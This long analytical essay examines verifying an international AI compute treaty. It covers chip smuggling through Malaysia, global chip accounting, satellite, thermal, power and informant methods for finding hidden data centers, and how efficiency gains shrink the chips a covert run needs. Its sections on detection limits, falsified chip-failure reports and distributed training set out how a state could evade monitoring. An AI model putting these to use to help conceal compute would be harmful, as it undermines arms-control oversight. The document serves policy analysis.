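### The gap in Malaysia's trade records

Customs records offer a check that doesn't depend on prosecutors, reporters or dealers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes a September 2026 analysis that found China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Smuggling would produce this gap, because an exporter who breaks American rules has good reason to disguise the shipment, while the importer can declare it honestly since the trade is legal in China.

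At the prices in the Super Micro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e. If importers declared the gray-market prices they had paid, the number would be closer to 100,000. Neither number can be added to the 660,000, which may include many of the same servers. Megaspeed's data centers, for example, are in Malaysia.

There are innocent explanations too. Importing countries usually record where goods originated, while exporting countries record where they think the goods are going. If a factory in Malaysia sends a server to China through Singapore, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. Malaysia makes enough servers for this to matter. TrendForce (2025) reported that Super Micro's new capacity in the state of Johor could produce up to 5,000 server racks a month, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn began mass production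 there in 2023. The two customs services may also put the same machine in different categories. And many servers contain no AI chips, or contained ones that China could still buy legally until April 2025.

Prices could help separate these explanations. A server in the Super Micro case cost roughly $250,000, many times the price of an ordinary one, so customs records listing both the number and value of machines would show which kind China was importing. Investigators could also check whether Malaysia's exports to Singapore and Hong Kong are large enough to account for the gap.

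Shipments into Malaysia are even harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems there in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier. Some of these may have gone on to China, but companies were also building data centers in Malaysia, and buyers everywhere were rushing to get chips before new American rules took effect.

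In a six-month count, C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, included only chips explicitly mentioned in available documents and trade data, without extrapolating. It concluded that its findings "almost certainly understate" the real volume. This is a safe conclusion, but it doesn't indicate whether the real volume is two or twenty times the count.

### Prices and the H20 ban

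The markup on smuggled chips is a rough measure of the incentive to smuggle them. It is usually 50% to 100% of the manufacturer's price, but one batch worth about $50 million from the manufacturer sold for $103 million, and another went from $180 million to only $230 million. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 cost little more than chips bought legally in the United States, and that buyers waited weeks for them instead of months. The small price difference could be consistent with the usual markup if chips were so scarce that American buyers were also paying more than the manufacturer's price.

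A smuggler's markup has to cover the shipments that authorities seize. Someone who sells at M times cost and loses a share q of shipments breaks even when

M × (1 − q) = 1

A smuggler who sells chips at twice their cost can lose half of all shipments and still break even. At 1.5 times the cost, the limit is a third, and at the markup in the $230 million deal, it is just over a fifth. Smugglers also have to pay for shell companies, warehouses and middlemen, so they must expect to lose less than this. A low markup may therefore mean that smuggling is easy and enforcement is weak.

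Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers could spend more than fifteen times as much as the Bureau of Industry and Security could spend on enforcing the chip controls. The agency's budget for export enforcement was $55 million in 2024, and it had one officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

Smuggling appears to have surged when the United States closed off a legal alternative in April 2025 by requiring a license to export Nvidia's H20. Nvidia had designed the chip for the Chinese market to comply with earlier controls. It was slow at training but good at inference, and Chinese companies had bought about 1.5 million by then. *The H20 Problem*, a report by the Washington think tank IFP, counted pending orders for another 1.3 million, worth more than $16 billion. In the three months after the license requirement began, smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of other Nvidia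 chips into China, according to the Financial Times. One dealer, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million worth.

Epoch AI converts that $1 billion to about 44,000 H100e over about three months, which is more than a quarter of its estimate for all of 2024. This is still much less than the roughly 195,000 H100e that China lost, which the 1.3 million H20s on order would have supplied, and this figure understates how useful H20s are for inference.

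In July 2025 the United States lifted its restriction on the H20, and demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall. China then restricted H20 imports, and Epoch AI could not tell whether the gray market recovered. The April rise and apparent July drop are the best evidence in these figures that tighter rules increase smuggling. But Nvidia's B200 was also becoming widely available that spring, and buyers would have wanted it even without the restriction.

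The increase from 2024 to 2025 is weaker evidence. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled computing power tripled, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100e, but Nvidia also shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Smugglers may have taken the same share of a larger supply. The number of smuggled chips rose by only about two-thirds, from 169,000 to 280,000, and the rest of the increase came from faster chips.

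Part of the increase also comes from Epoch AI's assumption, based on the Financial Times report, that some dealers may have been much larger during the H20 ban, which raises the estimate for 2025. Better price records could help show whether tighter rules or growing supply drove the increase. Tighter rules should have raised markups along with sales, whereas growing supply would have held markups steady or pushed them down. Too few deals are known to settle the question. A treaty that stopped chip production would end the growth in supply and make existing chips scarcer, so markups would probably rise.

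### Balancing the world's chip accounts

A treaty verifier would want to account for every chip, including the ones nobody has accused anyone of smuggling. In principle the calculation is simple:

chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips scrapped or destroyed − chips in storage or transit − chips found at declared sites

The closest thing to an account of the world's AI chips is a public estimate of who owns them. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e). This unit measures computing power, so the number of actual chips is different. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as 2.3 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*.

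The American companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Chinese companies own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The cloud company CoreWeave has about 850,000 H100e, and xAI has about 550,000. Together these owners have roughly 16.6 million H100e, which leaves about 3.4 million of the total without a named owner.

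Most of those 3.4 million are probably held openly by smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, other businesses and research laboratories that analysts have not counted one by one. But Epoch AI believes that smuggled chips mostly pass through server makers and small Asian cloud companies, so they would also fall within this remainder. If all 660,000 smuggled H100e were in it, they would make up about a fifth.

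The figures for named owners are estimates too. Epoch AI puts the capacity of Google's own chips between 3.1 million and 4.5 million H100e. That 1.4 million gap is more than twice the estimate for all chip smuggling into China.

An error of 1% in the world total is 200,000 H100e, enough to reach Arden's ceiling in about 35 hours if the chips were in a single cluster. Much larger errors happen even without any deception. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) describes how analysts failed to subtract Oracle's chips from the "Other" category, which inflated the world total by about a million H100e, or 5%. They corrected the mistake on April 15, nine days after announcing the database.

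Inspectors would be more accurate than this, because they could count chips by serial number instead of estimating them from company revenue. Random errors also tend to cancel out. If inspectors counted 100 data centers of equal size, each with an independent error of 1%, the error in the total would be only about 0.1%, or 20,000 H100e, which is still more than Arden's 12,000. A mistake in the method, like the one with Oracle's chips, wouldn't cancel out, because it affects every site in the same way.

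Chips in transit are also hard to count. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, about 60% of all compute ever sold was sold in the past twelve months, an average of a million H100e a month. Chips can take weeks or months to get from the manufacturer to a working cluster, so more than a million H100e could easily be legitimately in transit at any time. Nvidia also had $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, which is not included in the 20 million H100e.

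ChinaTalk's count made no allowance for chips that burn out, and a host could hide working chips by reporting them as failed. If 2% of Arden's 100,000 declared chips failed each year and it reported 3%, it could move 1,000 working chips a year to its hidden cluster. Inspectors could prevent this by requiring Arden to hand over every dead chip.

Chinese-made chips are a bigger gap in any scheme that starts with Nvidia's sales. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had supplied about 904,000 H100e (range 560,000 to 1.1 million). Huawei supplied most of them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, so these chips hardly affect the world total, but they matter a great deal when estimating China's own stock.

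Even records from the main factories may not be enough to establish how many chips exist. Grunewald and Fist cite reports that TSMC made 2 to 3 million dies for Huawei. A die is the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits, and Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two. Allowing for failures in assembly, that is enough for 750,000 to 1.1 million finished chips. In 2025, TSMC was under investigation over its role. To narrow that range, inspectors would need production records from TSMC and from the plants that turned the dies into finished chips, some of which may be in China.

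## Observation from outside: which data centers can be found

Production records can show that chips are missing, but a verifier has to learn the location of an undeclared data center from an informant or from observation. Arms controllers call monitoring that needs no permission from the watched state "national technical means". *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early catalog of ten ways to check an AI treaty, puts five in this group: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Analysts have had a lot of success finding large data centers that their owners advertise, but nobody has published a test on one that a government was trying to hide.

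### Buildings and cooling equipment

The best visible clue to an AI data center is its cooling equipment. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the machines that remove it usually stand on the roof or around the building, in rows of boxes with fans on top. Epoch AI also looks for rows of backup diesel generators and an electrical substation. A warehouse may be the same size and have the same white roof, but it has loading bays instead of generators and fans.

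The fans also indicate how large the data center is. Epoch AI's model converts their number and diameter into cooling capacity, then into electrical power, and then into a number of chips. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied a capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly what a permit stated. Most estimates are rougher, and Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Analysts also have to identify the equipment correctly. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1,500 MW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips.

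Satellite images are especially good for checking claims about a known site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, whose developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The report also describes xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, where the company had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines but photographs from a plane showed 35. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints.

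In both cases the analysts knew where to look and had a specific claim to check, as treaty inspectors would at a declared site. Searching a whole country is harder. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because even very large ones may look too generic.

Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometer, so a verifier could photograph a country of 300,000 square kilometers for as little as $4.5 million. Deciding which buildings are data centers is harder. If the country had a million large buildings and a computer program wrongly flagged one in 10,000 as a data center, inspectors would have 100 false leads to investigate along with any real ones.

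### Epoch AI's census

Epoch AI runs a public census of AI data centers. Its leads come mostly from company announcements, news reports, social media and existing databases. For example, Epoch's analysts learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from the New York Times. After reading that some were in Madison County, they searched satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings from a similar one they had already identified in Indiana. The analysts sometimes find one site while searching for another, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio.

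Once analysts have a location, they compare images from different dates with permits and company statements. For OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, estimates of each building's power capacity from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

The same approach works in China, with more guesswork. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data center in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 170 MW of computing equipment and 81,000 H100e. Without access to the site, analysts worked out when each building started running from the colored smears that spinning fans leave in satellite images, and in one case also from cars parked outside. Nobody was hiding the site. Construction began with an official ceremony, and the local government announced when one building had passed its completion filing. The images do not show what is inside, so the 81,000 figure depends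 on Epoch AI being right about which Huawei chips the buildings hold.

Epoch AI's census began in November 2025 with 13 of the largest data centers in the United States, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes the project's website as saying that these held about 15% of the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI's *data centers* gives the number of sites as 96.

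Neither percentage is a detection rate, because Epoch AI was not looking for hidden sites. It worked mainly on the largest data centers and mostly left out those that opened before 2024. Much of the remaining 54% is probably in ordinary data centers that the analysts have not yet studied, so a full search could find more than the census has. But most of the leads came from owners and reporters, and a secret project would produce far fewer leads, so the same percentage could also be far too high for hidden sites. Coverage tripled in about a year because Epoch AI did more work, not because data centers became easier to detect.

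A better test would give analysts images of a region where the examiners already know every data center, withhold all news and permits, and count how many sites the analysts find. The result would still apply only to undisguised sites.

### Heat

Thermal cameras can help show whether a facility is running. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, that the British company SatVu took from orbit at a resolution of 3.5 meters. SatVu could see which chillers and transformers were active. The company did not name the mine, but the best-known one in Rockdale uses 700 MW. A bitcoin mine gives off heat in much the same way as an AI data center, so verifiers could mistake one for the other.

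Smaller sites are much harder to pick out. In an investigation published by the Pulitzer Center, the news outlet Amenaza Roboto measured the heat from a data center in Pando, Uruguay, with a maximum capacity of 12 MW. The site became 2.1°C warmer than its surroundings after the data center opened, but only 0.32°C of that came from running the servers and their cooling. Most of the rest came from replacing plants with a roof and pavement, which any new warehouse would also do. Although the reporters knew exactly where the data center was, they needed almost 33,000 satellite readings from 25 years and two nearby warehouses for comparison to separate the two effects.

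Newer satellites should do better than Landsat, which the Uruguayan study used. Landsat's thermal sensor has a resolution of 100 meters, and the satellite passes over at 10:30 in the morning, when the sun is also heating the roofs. In March 2026, SatVu launched a satellite that has a resolution of 3.5 meters and can take images at night.

However, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) explains that the new satellite lacks the pair of infrared channels needed to measure the absolute temperature of the sea surface, and that the satellites with those channels produce much coarser images. Researchers have used such coarse images to follow warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometers, but that plant's capacity is about 5,900 MW, nearly 600 times the power of a 10 MW data center.

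### Electricity, permits and purchases

Most businesses use less electricity at night, while a data center's use barely changes. A verifier with access to utility records could look for this steady use, but cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills and cold-storage warehouses show it too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW.

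Electricity records are more useful once a verifier suspects a particular building. A training run of 10^25 FLOP on H100s takes about nine gigawatt-hours, roughly what 900 American homes use in a year. A verifier who knew how much electricity the building had used and which chips it held could calculate the largest run it might have done. Wasil and colleagues propose this kind of calculation but warn that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. The verifier can get the records only through the utility's cooperation or espionage, and the records may be incomplete if the site generates some of its own power.

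Permits often reveal more about future plans than images do. American developers normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may include blueprints, the address and the owner's name. But a government running a secret project can decline to publish its permits. Permits therefore make open countries easier to monitor than closed ones, which could become a grievance in treaty negotiations.

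Large purchases leave financial records. Epoch AI estimates that a 10 MW data center costs about $380 million, two-thirds of it for servers and networking. Wasil and colleagues suggest requiring banks to flag unusual purchases of AI hardware, as American banks already do for suspicious payments. In the early 2010s, one bank's report exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. A private smuggler would have more reason to worry about such reports than a finance ministry paying through a state-owned bank.

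### The size at which each method fails

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten examined how these signals weaken as a data center gets smaller. The descriptions below come from their analysis. The last column assumes the chips run at 40% of full speed.

| Chips | Power | Visible cooling | Where similar equipment is common | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger commercial buildings | 29 days |
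| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | More than nine months |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings | About eight years |

A data center with 10,000 H100e can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-meter building would stand out. A data center with 1,000 H100e doesn't look unusual from outside, and there are many more sites to check at that scale. A 2023 estimate used by Koopmanschap and Barten puts the number of data centers worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but they also capture only the exterior, and a country can close its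 airspace to them.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centers above roughly 10 MW and might fail below that. This threshold comes from one test, in which Joshua Clymer's classifier identified every data center above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, so the test included nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW. Arden's contractor, whose 6,000 chips draw about 7 MW, falls in that gap. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public knows about. A search based on cooling equipment could miss some large sites too, since the Amazon buildings without visible fans probably use more than 10 MW.

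The conversion of 10 MW to 10,000 H100e is based on the power use of Nvidia's H100 servers, and other chips give different results. At the ratio Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's Horinger site, 10 MW supports only about 4,800 H100e. At Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has 946 MW and 1.1 million H100e, 10 MW supports almost 12,000. A country limited to less efficient chips would therefore need a more conspicuous building to do the same work.

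The conclusions about 1,000 and 100 H100e are inferences from manufacturers' designs and surveys of American buildings. They seem sound, but nobody has tested them beyond Clymer's four small sites.

There is no test of whether deliberately hidden sites can be found, so any estimate rests on judgment. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide a cluster of 100,000 H100e, but that nobody could rule one out with full confidence. Such a cluster could reach Arden's ceiling in less than three days. They describe concealment as under-investigated and give no probability of detection. Their conclusion could fit a 1% chance of missing the site or a 50% chance, so a verifier cannot use their analysis to work out whether a government would be deterred.

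The million or so chips without a known owner also suggest a rough limit on the size of the largest possible hidden cluster. This limit would be useful for private smugglers but is a poor one for governments, because a government could use chips from a company whose purchases are all on record.

### Informants and intelligence

Small sites also employ fewer people who could report them. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, points out that hardware vendors, operators and air-conditioning technicians, as well as AI researchers, know about even a modest data center.

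Suppose each person who knows about a hidden cluster has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is 95% with 300 people, 63% with 100, and 18% with 20. Rewards and protection for people who report help, but they do not make up for a small team. Doubling each person's chance to 2% would raise the figure for 20 people only to 33%. In practice the chances are not independent, because one arrest could frighten everyone into silence.

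Wasil and colleagues model their rewards on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money received $83 million after a $415 million settlement. A treaty organization might collect no fine from a government it caught breaking the treaty, so its members would have to pay into a reward fund in advance. The money would also be little use to an informant who could not leave the country. Wasil and colleagues recommend anonymous reporting channels, legal support, job protection and cooperation between countries to protect whistleblowers across borders. For someone reporting their own government, asylum for the whole family would probably matter more than any of these.

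A government could also stop its staff from contacting the verifier. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular in-person interviews with employees. If inspectors interviewed everyone, or chose people at random, talking to an inspector would not by itself mark anyone as an informant. Baker and colleagues want whistleblowing to be narrow in scope and not public, so that staff could report a violation to the verifier without exposing unrelated secrets. But inspectors can hold interviews only at declared workplaces, and some people who know about a hidden site may never visit one.

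*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is optimistic about whistleblowers, because governments would probably sign such a treaty only when many people were worried about AI. That is plausible for the population as a whole, but a government would choose the staff of a secret project carefully and presumably avoid the people most worried about AI.

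Intelligence agencies may be able to recruit sources or break into computers, but there is little public evidence of how often they would succeed. They could also monitor a data center's outside connections, but Koopmanschap and Barten explain that the distinctive data traffic of a training run stays inside the cluster, so little of it would be visible. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise have to be close to the building, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

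### How access changes the search

The other five methods in Wasil and colleagues' catalog need more cooperation. Three involve inspecting data centers, chip factories and AI developers, and two depend on chips that report their location or forbidden uses. Cooperation also improves observation from outside. A treaty could open airspace to survey flights, give the verifier utility records and, like the START nuclear treaties, forbid interference with satellites.

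If a treaty allows challenge inspections, outside observers only need to produce a list of suspicious buildings short enough for inspectors to check, without proving that any of them is a secret data center. Suppose satellite images leave 300 suspicious buildings in Arden, and the treaty allows 20 short-notice visits a year. Visiting them all would take 15 years. If electricity records ruled out 95% of the buildings, inspectors could visit the other 15 within a year. But if the records had a one-in-four chance of wrongly clearing a hidden site, inspectors who visited only those 15 would have at least that chance of missing it, however thorough they were. A few visits to randomly chosen cleared buildings would help show how often the records wrongly clear a site.

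### Searching for buildings or tracking chips

Scher and Thiergart would prioritize tracking chips over searching for buildings. They think a government could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, which draws about six megawatts, and could link 20 such clusters for one large training run. A government could afford this even if splitting up the run made it 30% more expensive. They also argue that a search for data centers would be too broad. When they wrote, AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centers' electricity use, and some of the other data centers run classified government networks, so no country would want inspectors inside them.

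Scher and Thiergart accept that tracking chips from the factory misses those already sold, and urge governments to start tracking those before there is a treaty. They also recommend monitoring the construction of data centers. They say a state could hide 5,000 chips "if they have the chips to begin with", a condition already met by any government that bought chips before signing. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other parts of verification, but they do not conclude that researchers should concentrate on it, because progress may be easier elsewhere.

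The importance of older chips depends partly on whether factories keep making new ones. If the world's stock of AI compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, chips sold before the treaty would make up 40% of it after one year and 16% after two. Even then, a secret project using them could exceed a fixed limit on training runs. If the treaty stopped chip production, the older chips would remain the whole stock.

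## Compute trends: how a fixed limit covers less each year

Laws and draft treaties set thresholds in FLOP because inspectors can count chip-hours, but governments mainly worry about what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations. A fixed limit therefore covers fewer dangerous models each year, and a covert project needs fewer hidden chips to build one.

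### Thresholds in law

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, summarizes three legal thresholds and the strictest proposed one:

| Rule | Training compute | What a larger run triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer reports the run to the government and discloses its cybersecurity and risk management practices | In effect from October 2023 to January 2025 |
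| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Safety evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Transparency and incident reporting, with penalties of up to $1 million | In force |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training of an existing model | A ban | Proposal |

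None of the three laws forbids a run, however large, so a developer who doesn't report one avoids only some paperwork and testing. A ban would give developers much more reason to hide their runs.

Each law relies on the company to add up its own operations and recognize that it has crossed the threshold. Labs usually keep these totals secret from competitors. No inspector reruns a sample of the work, as one would under a treaty.

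The executive order also led to a proposed rule that would have required owners to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. The draft treaty would require registration of any cluster of more than 16 H100s.

### Fewer chips each year

An H100 running at 40% of its peak of roughly 10^15 operations a second performs about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days, so a run of 10^26 FLOP in that time takes about 29,000 chips.

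In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer would need only a sixth as many FLOP to reach the same capability a year later. The required cluster would shrink from 29,000 chips to about 4,800 after one year and 800 after two, by which time its power use would have fallen from 29 megawatts to less than one. After seven months, it would already use less than the roughly 10 megawatts below which satellite searches become unreliable.

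The models that countries may legally train also improve. After two years of sixfold annual gains in algorithmic efficiency, a run at Arden's ceiling of 10^25 FLOP achieves what would have taken 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP at the start, more than three times the threshold in California's law. If everyone has the same algorithms, Arden's hidden chips give it no greater advantage over its rivals than before, but both sides now have models that the treaty was meant to prevent.

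### How solid the sixfold figure is

Nobody can measure efficiency directly, but Epoch AI describes one way to estimate it. Analysts score many models on a common capability scale and gather data on the compute used for each. They then use statistics to estimate how much of the gain came from more compute and how much from better software. The estimate depends on compute figures that developers rarely confirm.

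Rahman uses an earlier estimate of a threefold gain each year. It covered only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because developers have improved the later stages too.

More recent evidence suggests a faster pace. Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before, with the change coming in April 2024. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the speedup to AI doing AI research.

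*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Since February 2026, the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has been falling about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025.

None of these figures measures efficiency alone, because more compute also raises scores and lowers loss. But if efficiency has sped up as much as METR thinks capabilities have, a sixfold yearly gain would become 36-fold (6 × 6) at double the pace, and still about tenfold at the low end of METR's interval.

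| Efficiency gain per year | Chips needed after one year | Chips needed after two years | Time until 10,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (Rahman's assumption for a treaty that restricts research) | 19,000 | 13,000 | 2.6 years |
| 3-fold (pretraining only) | 9,600 | 3,200 | Just under a year |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 4,800 | 800 | 7 months |
| 36-fold (sixfold at twice the pace) | 800 | 22 | Less than 4 months |

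After two years, a violator needs a large building in the first case and three servers in the last. The last row is an extreme case because it assumes that the recent pace continues for two more years and that new techniques work equally well at every scale.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that several of the most important algorithmic innovations give different benefits in small and large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A technique might make a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient.

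If analysts estimate efficiency mostly from the largest models, they will overstate what a small covert project would gain. The run needed for a given capability also shrinks each year into a range where efficiency techniques help less, so 800 chips after two years may be too few. The correction could be modest, though, because the run in the example shrinks 36-fold in two years, while Davidson's two runs differ by a factor of 100,000.

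### What Anthropic disclosed

Outside estimates of training compute turned out to be unreliable too. Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, disclosed in December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the state of the art (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said the same day that outsiders had generally overestimated Claude's training compute, according to a Chinese news report (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

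backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for treaties that rely on compute verification. The thread also reports McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute from outside the labs, revised an earlier guess about Anthropic's Opus 4 models. The guess had been 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute, and Nesov now thinks 25,000 more likely.

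Nesov was less alarmed than backslashN, because a treaty's threshold should depend on how much compute dangerous capabilities require. Kaplan wrote "most", so Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov guesses that matching one of them, Claude Fable 5.0, would still take about 10^26 FLOP even with the newest techniques. If so, the threshold is about right for now, but after another year of sixfold gains it would be well above the compute needed.

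McCandlish acknowledged that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP can miss capable models, and said that rules based on it alone had already failed to cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June. The company expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most competitors, because it believes it trains models more efficiently.

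The disclosure could also change the estimate of efficiency gains. If analysts overestimated compute by the same factor every year, the yearly gain they calculated is still right. But if their compute estimates were accurate one year and three times too high the next, a measured sixfold gain was really eighteenfold.

Verifiers would also struggle to detect a secret run from its results. Suppose Arden declares a run of 10^25 FLOP, and outsiders judge that the resulting model must have taken 3 × 10^25. Arden may have done the other 2 × 10^25 on its hidden chips, which would take 48 days, or it may have good engineers who needed less compute than outsiders assumed. Claude's history makes the second explanation quite believable. A verifier cautious enough to avoid a false accusation would also miss a real violation of that size.

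Overestimates also mislead searches. An analyst who thinks a capability takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP will look for clusters of 87,000 chips when 29,000 might be enough.

### Capability from outside the main training run

Thresholds work best when most of a model's ability comes from one large training run, and this has become less true. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a pretrained model attempt tasks such as math problems, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model to make successful ones more likely.

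*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes Kaplan's evidence of how much this can add. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical pretraining loss, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than any of them but scores only 137.

A rule that counts every stage of training would include the compute used for reinforcement learning, but one that counts only pretraining would treat o3 and GPT-4o as much the same. This is presumably why the draft treaty has a separate limit for further training. That limit is hard to check because much of the work in reinforcement learning is generating attempts, which is inference. To tell it apart from ordinary use, inspectors would need to know what the model was answering and why.

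Distillation means training a model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). The student can become better than one would expect from its own training compute, because it also benefits from the compute used to train the teacher. Nesov speculates that one recent Claude model was improved by distillation from a larger one.

Suppose a company trained a teacher model with 10^26 FLOP before a treaty set a ceiling of 10^25. Unless the treaty also covered old models, the company could keep using the teacher to train students that each stayed under the ceiling. Drafters could count the teacher's compute toward every student's total, but inspectors would then have to work out where each student's training data came from, which is hard because text written by a model looks much like other text.

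Developers can also let a finished model work longer on each problem, and Rahman notes that this extra run-time compute can substitute for extra training compute. Running models also takes less compute than it used to. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute supported about 1.8 times as much agent work. A limit on training runs doesn't address this, and a cap on chips, which does, also restricts every harmless use.

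### Training spread over many sites

Rahman's simulations suggest that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold by spreading the work over many sites, each too small to fall under any proposed registration rule, though this would cost more than using one data center. This is an extrapolation, because the largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU threshold.

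Proposed registration rules define a cluster only by its speed. Rahman would add memory, so that owners would have to register any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory. Rahman estimates that this would raise the cost of an illegal run of 10^25 FLOP by about half and require roughly five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality. More sites would require more purchases and staff, which would create more chances of a leak. Ordinary research workstations and single AI servers would stay well below the limit.

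Chip tracking should work better against scattered sites than against one hidden data center, because spreading out a run wastes compute, so it takes more chips. Rahman rates a chip registry with location checks as highly effective against private groups and moderately effective against states. But most chips already sold cannot report their location, and that gap will last as long as those chips remain useful.

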